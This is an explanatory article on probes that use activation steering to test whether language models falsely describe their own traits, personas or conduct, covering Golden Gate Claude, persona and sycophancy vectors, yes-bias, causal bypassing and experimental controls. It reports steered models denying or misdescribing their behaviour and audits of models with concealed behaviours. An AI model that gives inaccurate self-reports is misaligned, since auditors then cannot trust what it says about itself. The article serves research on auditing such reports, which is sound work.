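# False self-attribution probes: testing whether steering makes a language model wrongly claim a persona or behaviour

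## Steering, self-reports and what makes a claim about oneself false

A language model will reply fluently when asked whether it has a body, whether it flatters people or how it feels. Researchers can change its reply to the same question by altering the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer, a method called steering. In a false self-attribution probe, the experimenter steers the model towards a trait, a role or an emotion, asks it about itself, and checks whether it now claims something untrue, such as a persona, a habit or the authorship of a text. The name describes a family of tests for which the literature has no fixed term.

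The best-known example predates most of the tests. In May 2024 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had located millions of concepts inside its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model normally said it had no physical form when asked about it. When researchers at Anthropic turned up the bridge concept, it answered the same question with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The company then put the altered model online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the page that introduced it to the public, told users to expect responses such as advice to spend ten dollars on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, or a love story about a car that cannot wait to cross. The researchers had changed one internal quantity while the model ran, without telling it to play a part or training it further.

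Claude's false claim to be a bridge did no harm, because no one would believe it. Other self-reports, meaning what a model says about its own traits, states or conduct when asked, matter more. Someone who wants to know whether a model takes risks can give it a personality questionnaire, which takes less work than a full behavioural evaluation. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests this shortcut. Auditors also use self-reports to look for hidden bad habits in models. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a trained add-on that gets models to state what they have learned to do. The add-on beat all earlier auditing tools on a benchmark of 56 models with concealed behaviours.

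Anthropic also interviews its models when it assesses their welfare before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the concern the model raised most often was whether its self-reports were valid, since it might answer positively only because of its training. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the version 5.2 card's welfare assessment. If steering can produce "I am the bridge", it can presumably also produce "I am content" or "I never cut corners", and those errors would be much harder to spot.

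### How steering works

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through a stack of layers. For each token it carries a long list of numbers from layer to layer, 1,600 of them in the older model GPT-2-XL. This list is the residual stream. Every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in, and the model picks the next token from what the list contains at the top. The values at any point are the model's activations. Steering adds one more term, at a layer of the experimenter's choosing:

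h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream, v is the steering vector (a fixed list of numbers of the same length) and α is the dose. The remaining layers process h′ instead of h, while the prompt and the weights (the parameters learned in training) stay the same. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the same vector can have different effects in different contexts, because the outcome depends on h and on how the later layers process the sum.

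A steering vector is usually computed by subtracting one set of activations from another. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) used just two prompts, "Love" and "Hate". They ran a model on each, recorded the activations at one layer, and took the difference. Without steering, the model continued the words "I hate you because" with an insult. With the difference added, it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Adding a vector for weddings at the most effective layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

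A single pair of prompts is a noisy source, so Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds:

v = (1/N) Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

In this formula, p is a multiple-choice question, c₊ is the answer letter that shows the behaviour, c₋ is the letter that shows its opposite, a(…) gives the activations at the chosen layer when the model reads the question and letter together, and N is the number of pairs. The result is the average activation on the "positive" texts minus the average on the "negative" ones, hence the name difference of means. The two texts in a pair differ by one letter, so most of the activation unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. The contrast can also be neutral, as in *Steering Awareness* (2025), which subtracts the average activation over 152 neutral words from the activations on a prompt about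 the chosen concept.

Papers also scale their vectors differently, so a dose of 2 in one paper can't be compared directly with a dose of 2 in another. *Steering Awareness* leaves each vector at the length the subtraction gives it, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues scale each vector to unit length and then multiply it by the normal spread of activations along it.

Persona vectors apply the same subtraction to character traits. The pipeline in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) starts from a trait's name, such as "evil", and a plain-language description. It generates prompts that call for the trait and prompts that call for its opposite, collects the model's responses, and subtracts the average activations on responses without the trait from the average on responses with it. To check the vector, the researchers add it to the model's activations and see whether the trait appears. Models began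 to talk about unethical acts when the "evil" vector was added and made things up when the "hallucination" vector was added.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used this method on Llama 3.1 8B for 50 behaviours, with five prompts for each behaviour, five against it and 20 questions per prompt. As they increased the steering strength, the trait became more visible, peaked at a low or moderate setting and then faded, while the coherence of the text fell throughout. Across all trials, a judge model gave steered answers an average of 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for answers to ordinary prompts that asked for the behaviour. A strange claim from a heavily steered model may therefore be only a result of this loss of coherence.

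The bridge vector came from a different procedure. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network whose only job is to rebuild the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, each f is a non-negative number measuring how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and large values of f, and the second penalty drives most of those values to zero. The team's largest autoencoder had about 34 million directions, of which fewer than 300 were active per token on average.

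Such a direction is called a feature. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it, so its label is a hypothesis. Nearly all strong activations of the bridge feature fell on references to the bridge, but weak ones also fell on other San Francisco landmarks, so the label describes them less well.

To steer with a feature, the team "clamped" it, meaning they held its f at a chosen value whatever the input. Clamping f at c adds (c − f)d to the residual stream, so this is steering as before, with the feature's own direction as the vector. When they clamped the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. The texts behind the feature's label were about a bridge and had nothing to do with Claude, so they don't explain why the model made a claim about itself. There is more than one possible explanation.

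### Three standards of truth

The claim "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" is false on any reading. Before judging most self-reports, though, an evaluator has to decide what to check them against. This could be fixed facts about the system, its behaviour under the same steering, or its internal state at that moment.

Fixed facts are the easiest standard to apply because steering cannot change them. A language model has no hands, for example. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, without steering it, to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. Gemini wrote that it had "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan attribute the claim to mimicry of the many human accounts of writing in the training data. Because unsteered models can also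 make false claims about themselves, a probe has to count how many more appear under steering. The standard is less decisive for claims about mental activity. Gemini also wrote that it had started by thinking about the key characteristics of elephants, and Comșa and Shanahan allow that a charitable reader could match this to activity in the early layers.

Checking a claim against conduct takes more work, because someone has to measure the conduct. By this standard, "I take risks" is true if the model takes more risks than usual when it has something to lose, under the same vector and dose as when it made the claim. Kocielnik and colleagues do this by injecting the same direction while the model fills in a questionnaire and while it plays a gambling game, in separate sessions so that its answers in one cannot influence its choices in the other.

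The internal state is the hardest standard, partly because a self-report can match the state by luck. For example, a model could correctly say "I am sad" only because sad words had become more likely everywhere. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore requires a self-report to be both accurate and grounded, meaning that the model makes the claim because it is true. Comșa and Shanahan's definition of introspection likewise requires a causal process that links the state to the report.

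Comșa and Shanahan allow the link between a model's state and its self-report to be indirect. Their example is sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. They told Gemini 1.0 Pro that it had this setting, set it low, and asked for an estimate. The model pointed to its own consistent, unadventurous answers and replied that the temperature was relatively low. (At a high temperature, it gave a garbled denial that it had the setting.) They count the correct answer as a minimal case of introspection, since the temperature shaped the text and the text shaped the report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds this definition too weak, because it includes anything a model could infer by reading its own output. The stricter view seems more useful for steering experiments, because steering affects a model's text throughout, and a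 second, unsteered model could detect those effects just as well. State tracking here means a self-report that the model makes because it registers its own internal state, and that disappears when the state does.

A single claim can pass one of these standards and fail another. Anthropic's researchers also found a feature for sycophantic praise in Claude 3 Sonnet. When a user boasted of having invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses", the ordinary model corrected the user, but the model with the feature turned up fawned. If someone had then asked the steered model about its habits and it had answered "I flatter", the answer would have been right about its conduct under steering but wrong, at least going by this exchange, about the model Anthropic had released. The answer would also have matched the internal state the researchers had put there, but that match would not show whether the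 state had caused the answer or the model had simply read its own fawning reply a few lines earlier. The wording of the question can settle part of this, because "Did you flatter the user just now?" and "Do you tend to flatter users?" have different correct answers.

An experimenter also cannot tell from a vector's label how the steered model will behave. Panickssery and colleagues added a sycophancy vector to Llama 2 7B, and the model told a user who proposed eating only dessert that this was a great idea. In the larger 13B version, however, the sycophancy vector did not increase sycophancy on multiple-choice questions. The average probability of choosing the sycophantic answer was 0.63 without steering and 0.60 with it. The method itself worked on the 13B model, since a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction and changes from developers) raised the average probability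 of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. If the 13B model had claimed under sycophancy steering that it now flattered more, the claim would have been false on that test. The simpler claim "I flatter" would not have been obviously false even without steering, because the probability of a sycophantic answer was already 0.63.

### Claim against conduct

Since an experimenter can measure what a model claims and what it does, with and without steering, the conduct standard gives four possible outcomes.

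| | Conduct changes | Conduct does not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim changes** | Claim and conduct both move | False self-attribution |
| **Claim does not change** | Unreported change | No visible effect |

Kocielnik and colleagues give an example for each cell. Vectors built from descriptions of thrill-seeking people changed how four models described themselves but left their gambling within the range that random vectors produce, which is false self-attribution. Vectors built from the models' own earlier bets changed the gambling a great deal and the questionnaire answers hardly at all. Vectors built from direct orders to take maximum risks changed both, although much of their effect on the gambling came from cues about quantity, such as flipping as many cards as possible. The random vectors, used as the baseline, fill the last cell.

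The conduct considered in the table has to be the conduct that the claim is about. Golden Gate Claude did change its behaviour, and "I keep bringing up the bridge" would have been a correct self-report, but no behaviour could make "I am the bridge" true. Unreported change can also involve a false claim. If a model called itself cautious before steering and still does so afterwards, but now bets heavily, its claim has become false because steering changed its behaviour without changing its self-description.

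The direction of each change also matters, because a model's claims can move the opposite way from its conduct. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector that moves claims with the reverse of one that moves conduct, and got models that reported one attitude to risk while acting on the opposite one. Claim and conduct had both changed, so the table would put these models in the top left cell, where a careless reader would take them for accurate. When the team reversed neither vector, claim and conduct rose or fell together. The models then described the shift in their gambling correctly, but only because the experimenters had added a second vector for that purpose.

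## How steering can lead a model to make a claim about itself

Even an accurate self-report under steering, like those of the gamblers in the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Steering can lead a model to make a claim such as "I take risks" in at least five ways, several of which can act at once: leakage, yes-bias, the model's reading of its own altered text, a change of character, and state tracking.

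### Leakage

A steering vector raises the probability of words on some topic, and those words can turn up in whatever the model is writing, including a sentence about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that is steered toward the word "love" and asked what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about" and continues with "love" because steering has made that word more likely. The sentence reads like a report, but the model need not have registered any thought about love before producing the word.

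Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found signs of this in the large open model Qwen3-235B. They told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into it, steered it towards a word, and asked whether it detected anything and what the thought was about. When they switched the steering off at the end of the question, the model claimed a detection about as often as when they left it on. But for steering in the later layers, switching it off made the model mention the right word much less often, so naming the word seems to have depended on continued steering. When the model named a wrong word, it said "apple" three times out of four.

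Leakage affects answers about other people too. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a study of models steered towards pain, found that at a high dose a model's report on its own state and its judgement of a neutral passage by someone else turned into the same kind of steered prose. At a lower dose the model still answered the question and rarely named pain. A vector can also affect the form of an answer without producing any claim. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), a model steered towards switching into French answered in French and denied that anything was unusual.

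### Yes-bias

If the question is "Do you take risks?", steering only has to make "yes" more likely. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, measured this in Llama-3.1-8B using logits, the raw scores a model gives to each possible next token:

Δ = [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] with steering − [logit(Yes) − logit(No)] without steering

They calculated Δ for a question about whether the model had detected an injected thought, and for questions such as "Is the Moon made of green cheese?" Across 40 combinations of layer and dose, the two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.006 logits, which is indistinguishable from zero. A "yes" to the first question therefore carried no information about the injection.

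In larger models the bias can be narrower and easier to miss. Steered Qwen3-235B almost never said yes when Lederman and Mahowald asked it directly whether it was human. They then put false claims into a set-up like that of the real test, including the warning that half of the trials would involve an intervention. At one layer and steering strength, the model said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed in 16% of coherent trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. A control using ordinary trivia questions would not have revealed this bias.

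### Reading its own altered text

A model's next word depends on everything it has written so far. If steering has altered that text, the model can detect from it that something is wrong, as any reader could.

A claim that steering leads a model to make about itself can easily pass for self-monitoring. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B everyday questions while boosting an unrelated feature on every token. In one run, they asked how to calculate probability while boosting a feature labelled as being about body positions. The model rambled about standing, sitting and lying down, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a reasonable explanation of probability. It restarted like this in 7.4% of steered answers, and about half of these restarts led to a better answer. Without steering,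 the models in the study never restarted in 7,892 answers.

"I made a mistake" is a self-report, and here it was accurate. To find out what had triggered it, the team took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers written under steering and had the same model continue them without steering, a technique called prefilling. The model restarted its answer in 7.0% to 13.5% of runs, depending on the length of the prefilled text. With steering on, it restarted in only 2–3% of runs on the same questions. This is below the overall rate of 7.4% because the comparison left out questions on which the model had corrected itself early. Restarts improved the answer about 95% of the time without steering, compared with about 50% with it.

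The off-topic text was enough to trigger the correction, and steering seems to have interfered with it. This doesn't prove that the steered model relied on the text alone. When McKenzie and colleagues switched off 26 features associated with self-correction, restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features caused no such drop. But those 26 features were more active during off-topic writing, so they may also be responding to the text. The model could have restarted without detecting the steering.

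The model's ability to stay on topic afterwards is harder to explain. Sensible sentences about probability make further sensible sentences more likely, so the team measured how much this helps, using 447 corrected answers. Steered text scored 8.7 for relevance with no lead-in and 30.4 when it followed on-topic text of the same length as the corrected part. The text the model had originally written after correcting itself scored 54.5, so ordinary on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest may arise because the wording of the correction is a better guide than a generic passage, or because some internal process counteracts the vector. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

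Text and internal state can also act together. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) compares a model's choices after a transcript written under steering with its choices when it processes the same transcript again without steering. The words alone shifted the choices, but the shift was generally larger when the model kept its steered activations. A model also does not always report what its text shows. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, an unsteered reader recognised pain in the steered model's answers that the steered model did not report.

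### A change of character

A chat model writes the lines of a speaker, normally a helpful assistant. Steering can change who that speaker seems to be, and the model then describes itself as such a person would. Gemini claimed to have recited its poem aloud even without steering, and Comșa and Shanahan interpret this as role play. A model steered with a vector derived from descriptions of thrill-seekers might say that it loves danger and add that it goes skydiving at weekends. If steering works this way, rather than through yes-bias, the model should answer "no" when asked whether it prefers a quiet evening at home.

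The false self-attribution that Kocielnik and colleagues found with such vectors is consistent with a change of character, but it doesn't rule out the other routes. "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" could mean that the speaker has become the bridge, or bridge words may have leaked in after "I am". Asking the model what the user looks like would help distinguish these explanations, because leakage should put the bridge into that answer too.

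### State tracking

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) test state tracking in a way that rules out several of the other routes. The model reads a fixed text with ten labelled words. They add a concept vector at one of those words, or at none, and the model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't read its own altered text before answering. A general tendency to say "yes" also wouldn't help the model choose the right label from the ten.

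Three models from different families named the right word in 44% to 66% of trials on average, against 10% for random guessing. Random directions of the same length gave results below chance, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the success. The team had chosen the layer, dose and concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so these figures show what the models can do under favourable conditions. False alarms were also common in some versions of the task. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection when the digit labels were shuffled.

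Zou and colleagues then traced the answer through the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. A small group in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change at all, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When they replaced the first group's outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model reported fewer changes. When they directed the later heads to a different word, the model tended to name that word instead. This is good evidence that the answers depended on an internal signal, but the signal concerned the location of a disturbance, which is very different from knowing that one is risk-seeking.

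### Causal bypassing

To test whether a self-report depends on an internal state, researchers usually change the state and check whether the report changes with it. They hope to find this:

intervention → state → report

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, point out that the same result can come from this:

state ← intervention → report

In causal bypassing, an intervention changes a model's state and separately produces a report that happens to be accurate, so the report does not depend on the state. For example, a model might learn from training to take risks and also memorize the sentence "I am risk-seeking". It would keep saying this even if it lost its appetite for risk. Similarly, a hint in the prompt can affect a model's reasoning and separately lead the model to mention the hint. In the case of steering, a "bread" vector can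 make a model say that it is thinking about bread simply because the vector makes it talk about bread.

The bread example is leakage. Yes-bias is also a bypass when "yes" happens to be the right answer, and so is a change of character if the vector makes the speaker talk like a gambler and separately makes the model bet more. A model reading its own text is usually not a bypass. If its bets reflect its risk appetite and it reads them, its report depends on that appetite through the text. This becomes a bypass if the vector affected the text directly rather than through its risk appetite. A bypass produces the same report as state tracking, but the report doesn't depend on the state. Strictly, "bypass" covers only accurate reports, but the same shortcuts produce false ones when the vector changes the model's words without changing its state.

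Bypassing happens in practice. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report small internal quantities, such as how strongly one neuron fired on a particular word. A neuron's activation is a single number, so the team could overwrite it and check whether the report changed to match. After ordinary training, Llama-3.2-1B reported the natural values well on new text. But when the team overwrote the values, its reports for neurons in late layers were no better than chance unless the word came at the end of the text. The model had apparently learned to infer the number from other things that vary with it. Training on overwritten values fixed most of the problem. Tang and colleagues accept a report as faithful only if it is right for both natural and overwritten values, since a model that succeeds only on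 overwritten values may just be detecting an anomaly.

Morris and Plunkett thought that one existing result avoided the problem: Anthropic's Claude models can sometimes tell that a researcher has injected a concept. A vector for capital letters has nothing to do with injections, so it is hard to see how it could directly cause the answer "yes, I detect one". A reader named Derek disagreed in a comment on their post. He imagined a playwright who has bet $1,000 that he can work the word "aardvark" into a play about a neuroscientist. When the scientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether he feels anything, the playwright has the patient say yes, because that makes it easier to bring up an aardvark. A steered model might likewise say "yes" because that answer leads to the injected topic.

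The post now includes a note that even this result might not avoid the problem. Jack Lindsey, who ran the original experiment, then changed the prompt so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice after answering "no", and the results were similar. This weakens the objection, since answering "no" now also let the model bring up the injected concept. A participant in the thread suggested a harder test, in which the experimenter says that any injected thought will be about one topic and then injects another. If the model answers "yes" only because that lets it bring up the injected topic, it should then lean towards "no".

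### What each route predicts

Six tests help to separate the routes. The table shows the results expected when a model claims to have some trait and only one route is acting.

| Test | Leakage | Yes-bias | Own text | Change of character | State tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question about someone else | Topic appears there too | "Yes" rises there too | Claim follows whoever's text shows the trait | Claim mostly stays with the speaker | Claim stays with the model |
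| Absurd claim | No rise unless it touches the topic | Rises | No rise | Rises if it suits the character | No rise |
| Equally disruptive random direction | No claim of the trait | "Yes" may rise too | No claim unless the text shows the trait | No claim of the trait | No claim of the trait |
| Unsteered reader of the text | No claim unless the text shows the topic | No rise | Same claim | May pick up the character from the text | Less accurate than the steered model |
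| Steering stopped before the answer | Fades | Fades if the question is also unsteered | Stays | Stays if the text has set up the character | Ends with the state; a report on the earlier state may survive |
| Actual conduct | Need not change | Need not change | Matches what the text shows | May or may not change | Matches if the state drives it |

State tracking would be the best explanation if a steered model met all six of these conditions. It would claim the trait for itself but not for others, and reject absurd claims as firmly as it did before steering. It would not claim the trait when steered along random directions, and it would judge itself more accurately than an unsteered model reading the same text. Its claim would match its behaviour and disappear when the state disappeared.

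None of these results alone shows how steering led to the claim. A claim that matches the model's behaviour can still be a bypass. If an unsteered reader can't reproduce the claim, the model is less likely to have inferred it from its own text, but leakage and yes-bias remain possible. Leakage would also be consistent with a random direction producing no claim. A claim that persists after steering ends may come from stored activations for earlier tokens, which the model uses as it writes.

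Prompt length can distort a comparison between a model's claims about itself and its claims about another model. Lederman and Mahowald found that, at some layers, Qwen claimed to detect injections in itself far more often than in another model, and they first took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. But the prompt asking about the other model was much longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, it claimed to detect injections about as often as it had for the other model. A gap often remained when both prompts were short, but they are now less confident in their original interpretation.

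### What should count as introspection

Researchers who agree on the results can still disagree about whether to call them introspection. Comșa and Shanahan's definition allows a model to infer its state from its own output. It draws on philosophical accounts in which people learn about their own minds in much the same way as they learn about other people's. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests that the key to making this definition plausible is spelling out the causal link it requires.

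*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that a report can be accurate and caused by the state it describes without being introspective. In its example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake up. If the person then correctly says that they have a fever, the fever has caused an accurate report, but few people would call it introspection. The paper instead requires privileged access, which means that the process behind the report must be more reliable than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same or less computation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behaviour.

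Song and colleagues also reran Comșa and Shanahan's temperature test on four newer models, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it, and no better than chance. This undermines the best example for the permissive definition, since the reports mostly reflected the sentence's style.

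In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey sets out four criteria for introspective awareness. A model's report about its internal state must be accurate, grounded in that state, and internal, meaning the model did not infer it from its own output. The model must also have a metacognitive representation, meaning it has registered a fact about its state and isn't just turning an impulse into a word. Lindsey says his experiments offer only indirect evidence for this last criterion.

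Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also think that privileged access is not enough. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large would reliably detect interventions without monitoring the state itself. In their experiments, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected some real injections, but they also often reported an injection when the prompt had merely told them that they were obsessed with a topic. Even with "the text was manipulated" as a third option, the models could not reliably tell injections from prompts. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is introspection by Lindsey's criteria, provided that the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change. Part of this dispute is about what "introspection" means. The experiment does show, however, that "I detect an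 injection" can mean no more than "something is unusual".

Suppose a steered model that gambles more than usual places ten reckless bets and correctly concludes from them that it is risk-seeking. Whether this is introspection depends on the definition. Comșa and Shanahan count it as introspection, because the model's appetite for risk shaped the bets and the bets shaped the answer. Song and colleagues would not, since another model could read the same bets and reach the same conclusion with the same amount of computation. The answer also fails Lindsey's internality criterion.

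If the experimenters ask in a new session, the model has no bets to read. The steered model may then answer more accurately than an outsider who sees only the question. But it could have this advantage even if the vector had only made it mention risk in its answer, so privileged access alone seems not to rule out some bypasses. Comșa and Shanahan's definition would exclude that answer, because the appetite for risk did not help cause it.

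Testing Lindsey's grounding criterion would require removing the appetite for risk while keeping the vector's other effects, then checking whether the claim disappeared. The models in Kocielnik and colleagues' study whose claims matched their gambling would presumably fail this test, because separate vectors changed their claims and their bets. "Are you risk-seeking?" is a poor question for testing the metacognitive criterion, since an impulse to talk about risk could produce the answer directly. It would be better to ask whether the model's attitude to risk has changed from its usual one. Singh and colleagues' result suggests adding a control that makes the model reckless through the prompt, without intervening on its activations.

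An auditor who wants to know how a model gambles today may be satisfied with a report that the model infers from its own bets, as long as those bets are typical. Morris and Plunkett want grounding for untested situations. A stored sentence such as "I am risk-seeking" may stop being true in a new setting, whereas a report that depends on the state it describes is more likely to change when that state does.

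## How a probe is built, controlled and scored

To test whether steering makes a model falsely call itself risk-seeking, an experimenter must first choose how to judge whether the claim is true. The obvious standard is the model's behaviour, so the experiment needs a task in which the model can take risks. For a claim such as "something has altered my processing", the experimenter already knows whether it is true because they made the alteration.

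### From a trait to a measured claim

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 traits in open models, builds its steering vectors in the same way as Anthropic's persona vectors. It applies each vector at six strengths from 0 to 2.5, where 0 is the unsteered baseline.

Before asking the model about itself, the experimenter should check that the vector changes the model's behaviour. Vectors for personas fail this check more often than vectors for traits. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scored how well a model's answers showed a target character. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and ordinary prompting of Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9. For public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. If a model steered towards a public figure still calls itself an AI assistant, the vector may be too weak to produce the persona.

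Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used a simple version of this check in *Don't Ask*. For each of 20 user messages, a model wrote one response with a "happy" vector added and one with it subtracted, and a second model, the judge, picked the response that sounded happier. They did the same for interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. The judge chose the intended response 63% to 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

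A vector can also pass this check and still carry unwanted material, such as a tendency to agree with questionnaire items. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve "shortcut" directions for features of this kind, including task wording, quantities and answer format, and subtracted them from each steering vector:

v′ = v − Σ (v · qᵢ) qᵢ

Here the qᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the shortcuts, and v · qᵢ measures how much of v lies along each one. The vectors that changed self-reports kept about 65% of their effect, so roughly a third of the change depended on features that may be unrelated to risk.

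The experimenter then chooses a layer and a dose. *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, the study of injected pain, expresses the dose as the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. At a dose of 0.6, the vector is 60% as long as the typical activation, and this scaling makes doses easier to compare across models. Kocielnik and colleagues picked their main dose in pilot runs, then repeated the experiment at doses from half to eight times the main one. If an experimenter instead picks the setting with the most false claims and reports the rate from those same runs, without a separate pilot, the reported rate will be too high.

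Steering can also cover different parts of the exchange. If it stays on while the model answers, the vector can put words directly into the answer. If it is on while the model reads the question, the model may represent the question differently and so answer a slightly different one. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, calls this second effect probe-encoding perturbation and removes it by switching steering off before the question.

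Switching steering off before the question may also remove most of its effect. Martorell and Bianchi asked LLaMA 3B to rate its happiness from 0 to 9 and compared steering towards sadness with steering towards happiness. Steering moved the rating by 0.46 points when applied throughout the exchange, 0.47 when applied only from the question onwards, and −0.01 when applied only before the question. Earlier steering mattered much for only one of the four traits, focus, where it moved the rating by 0.81 points out of a full effect of 2.75. To get strong claims from the model, an experimenter will usually have to steer during the answer, and will then need controls for leakage.

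### Writing the questions

A direct question such as "Are you risk-seeking?" is easy to score, but yes-bias can distort the answer. Also asking the reverse, "Do you avoid risks?", helps because a general rise in agreement would make the model say yes to both. An indirect question doesn't name the trait. Kocielnik and colleagues used one questionnaire to ask about willingness to do specific risky things, and calculated a risk-taking profile from a second, general personality inventory.

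Forced-choice questions avoid yes-bias because they don't offer "yes" as an answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes two experiments by Godet. The first found a yes-bias like the one Hahami and colleagues measured. The second had no yes-or-no answer, and the model still detected injections more often than chance. Yes-bias therefore made the first test unreliable, but it didn't fully explain the model's ability to detect injections.

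A model choosing from a list may favour the first option or a particular word. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* shuffles the options for every task. It includes "nothing" as an option so that there is a correct answer when nothing has happened, but a model can also choose "nothing" as a safe default. The study therefore adds a version with only two options, such as pain and sadness, and checks how far steering shifts the model's preference from its unsteered level.

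The study also varies how much the question reveals about the intervention. One wording mentions that researchers may have intervened, another describes concept injection, and a third just asks how the model feels right now. A model that reports a change only under the first two may be going along with the premise. In another version, the model completes the words "Right now I feel", and a second model classifies the completed sentence without seeing anything else.

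### Scoring the answers and measuring conduct

An experimenter can let the model answer and count its claims, or read the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. For a rating from 0 to 9, Martorell and Bianchi take the average digit weighted by probability:

r = 0·p(0) + 1·p(1) + … + 9·p(9)

Scoring by answer probabilities picks up shifts too small to change the digit the model would write. For false self-attribution, though, the count of claims should come first. If steering raises the probability of "yes" from 2% to 6%, the model still nearly always denies the trait.

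It also helps to score different kinds of success separately. Zou and colleagues asked models to say which word had been altered, and report correct "none" answers on untouched trials separately from correct positions on altered ones. A single combined score could make a model that always answered "none" look better at detecting alterations than it is.

Strong steering produces answers that fit no category. At the highest dose in the pain study, at least 65% of the reports that models gave while still steered towards pain had no usable category, and a judge model from a different family had to label them without knowing the condition. Steering makes such answers more common, so discarding them leaves an unrepresentative sample. It is safer to count claims, denials, evasions and unreadable answers separately, and to report claims as a share of all trials.

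A probe needs to measure the model's conduct in a separate session from its claims, with the same vector, layers and dose. Kocielnik and colleagues used two games in which the model decides how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon, gaining more with each step but risking a loss. They subtracted the result with the vector reversed from the result with it added, and divided by the spread of the same difference across eight random directions. They counted an effect only if it lay more than 3.5 of these units from the random average. Because they measured claims on the same kind of scale, they could fairly report that steering changed a claim but not the conduct. Such a result applies only to the games they tested, since a model that plays cards cautiously might still take risks elsewhere.

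### What each control rules out

A rise in claims under steering has many possible causes, and each control removes one or two of them.

| Control | What the experimenter runs | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Sham | The same trial with nothing added | Claims the model makes anyway |
| Norm-matched random direction | A meaningless direction as long as the steering vector | Effects of adding any vector of that length |
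| Impact-matched random direction | A meaningless direction that disturbs the output as much as the steering vector | Claims triggered by disruption |
| Text-only | The unsteered model sees the text written under steering as its own and answers about itself | Reports the model could infer from its own words |
| Same steering, someone else's text | The steered model answers the same question about another speaker | Leakage and yes-bias |
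| Unsteered reader | An unsteered model judges the steered text as someone else's | Reports that any reader could make |
| Absurd claims | The steered model answers questions whose answer is plainly no | Yes-bias |
| Linear probe | A simple classifier tries to read the state from the activations | Silence because there was nothing to report |
| Trained reporter | A copy of the model, trained to report the state, takes the same test | Silence because the test cannot register a true report |

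Most random directions have little to do with anything the model computes, so they disturb its output less than a meaningful vector of the same length. *Latent Introspection* (2026) replaced its concept vectors with random noise of equal length and found almost no shift towards "yes". By Ferrara's argument, a more disruptive random direction might still have produced a shift.

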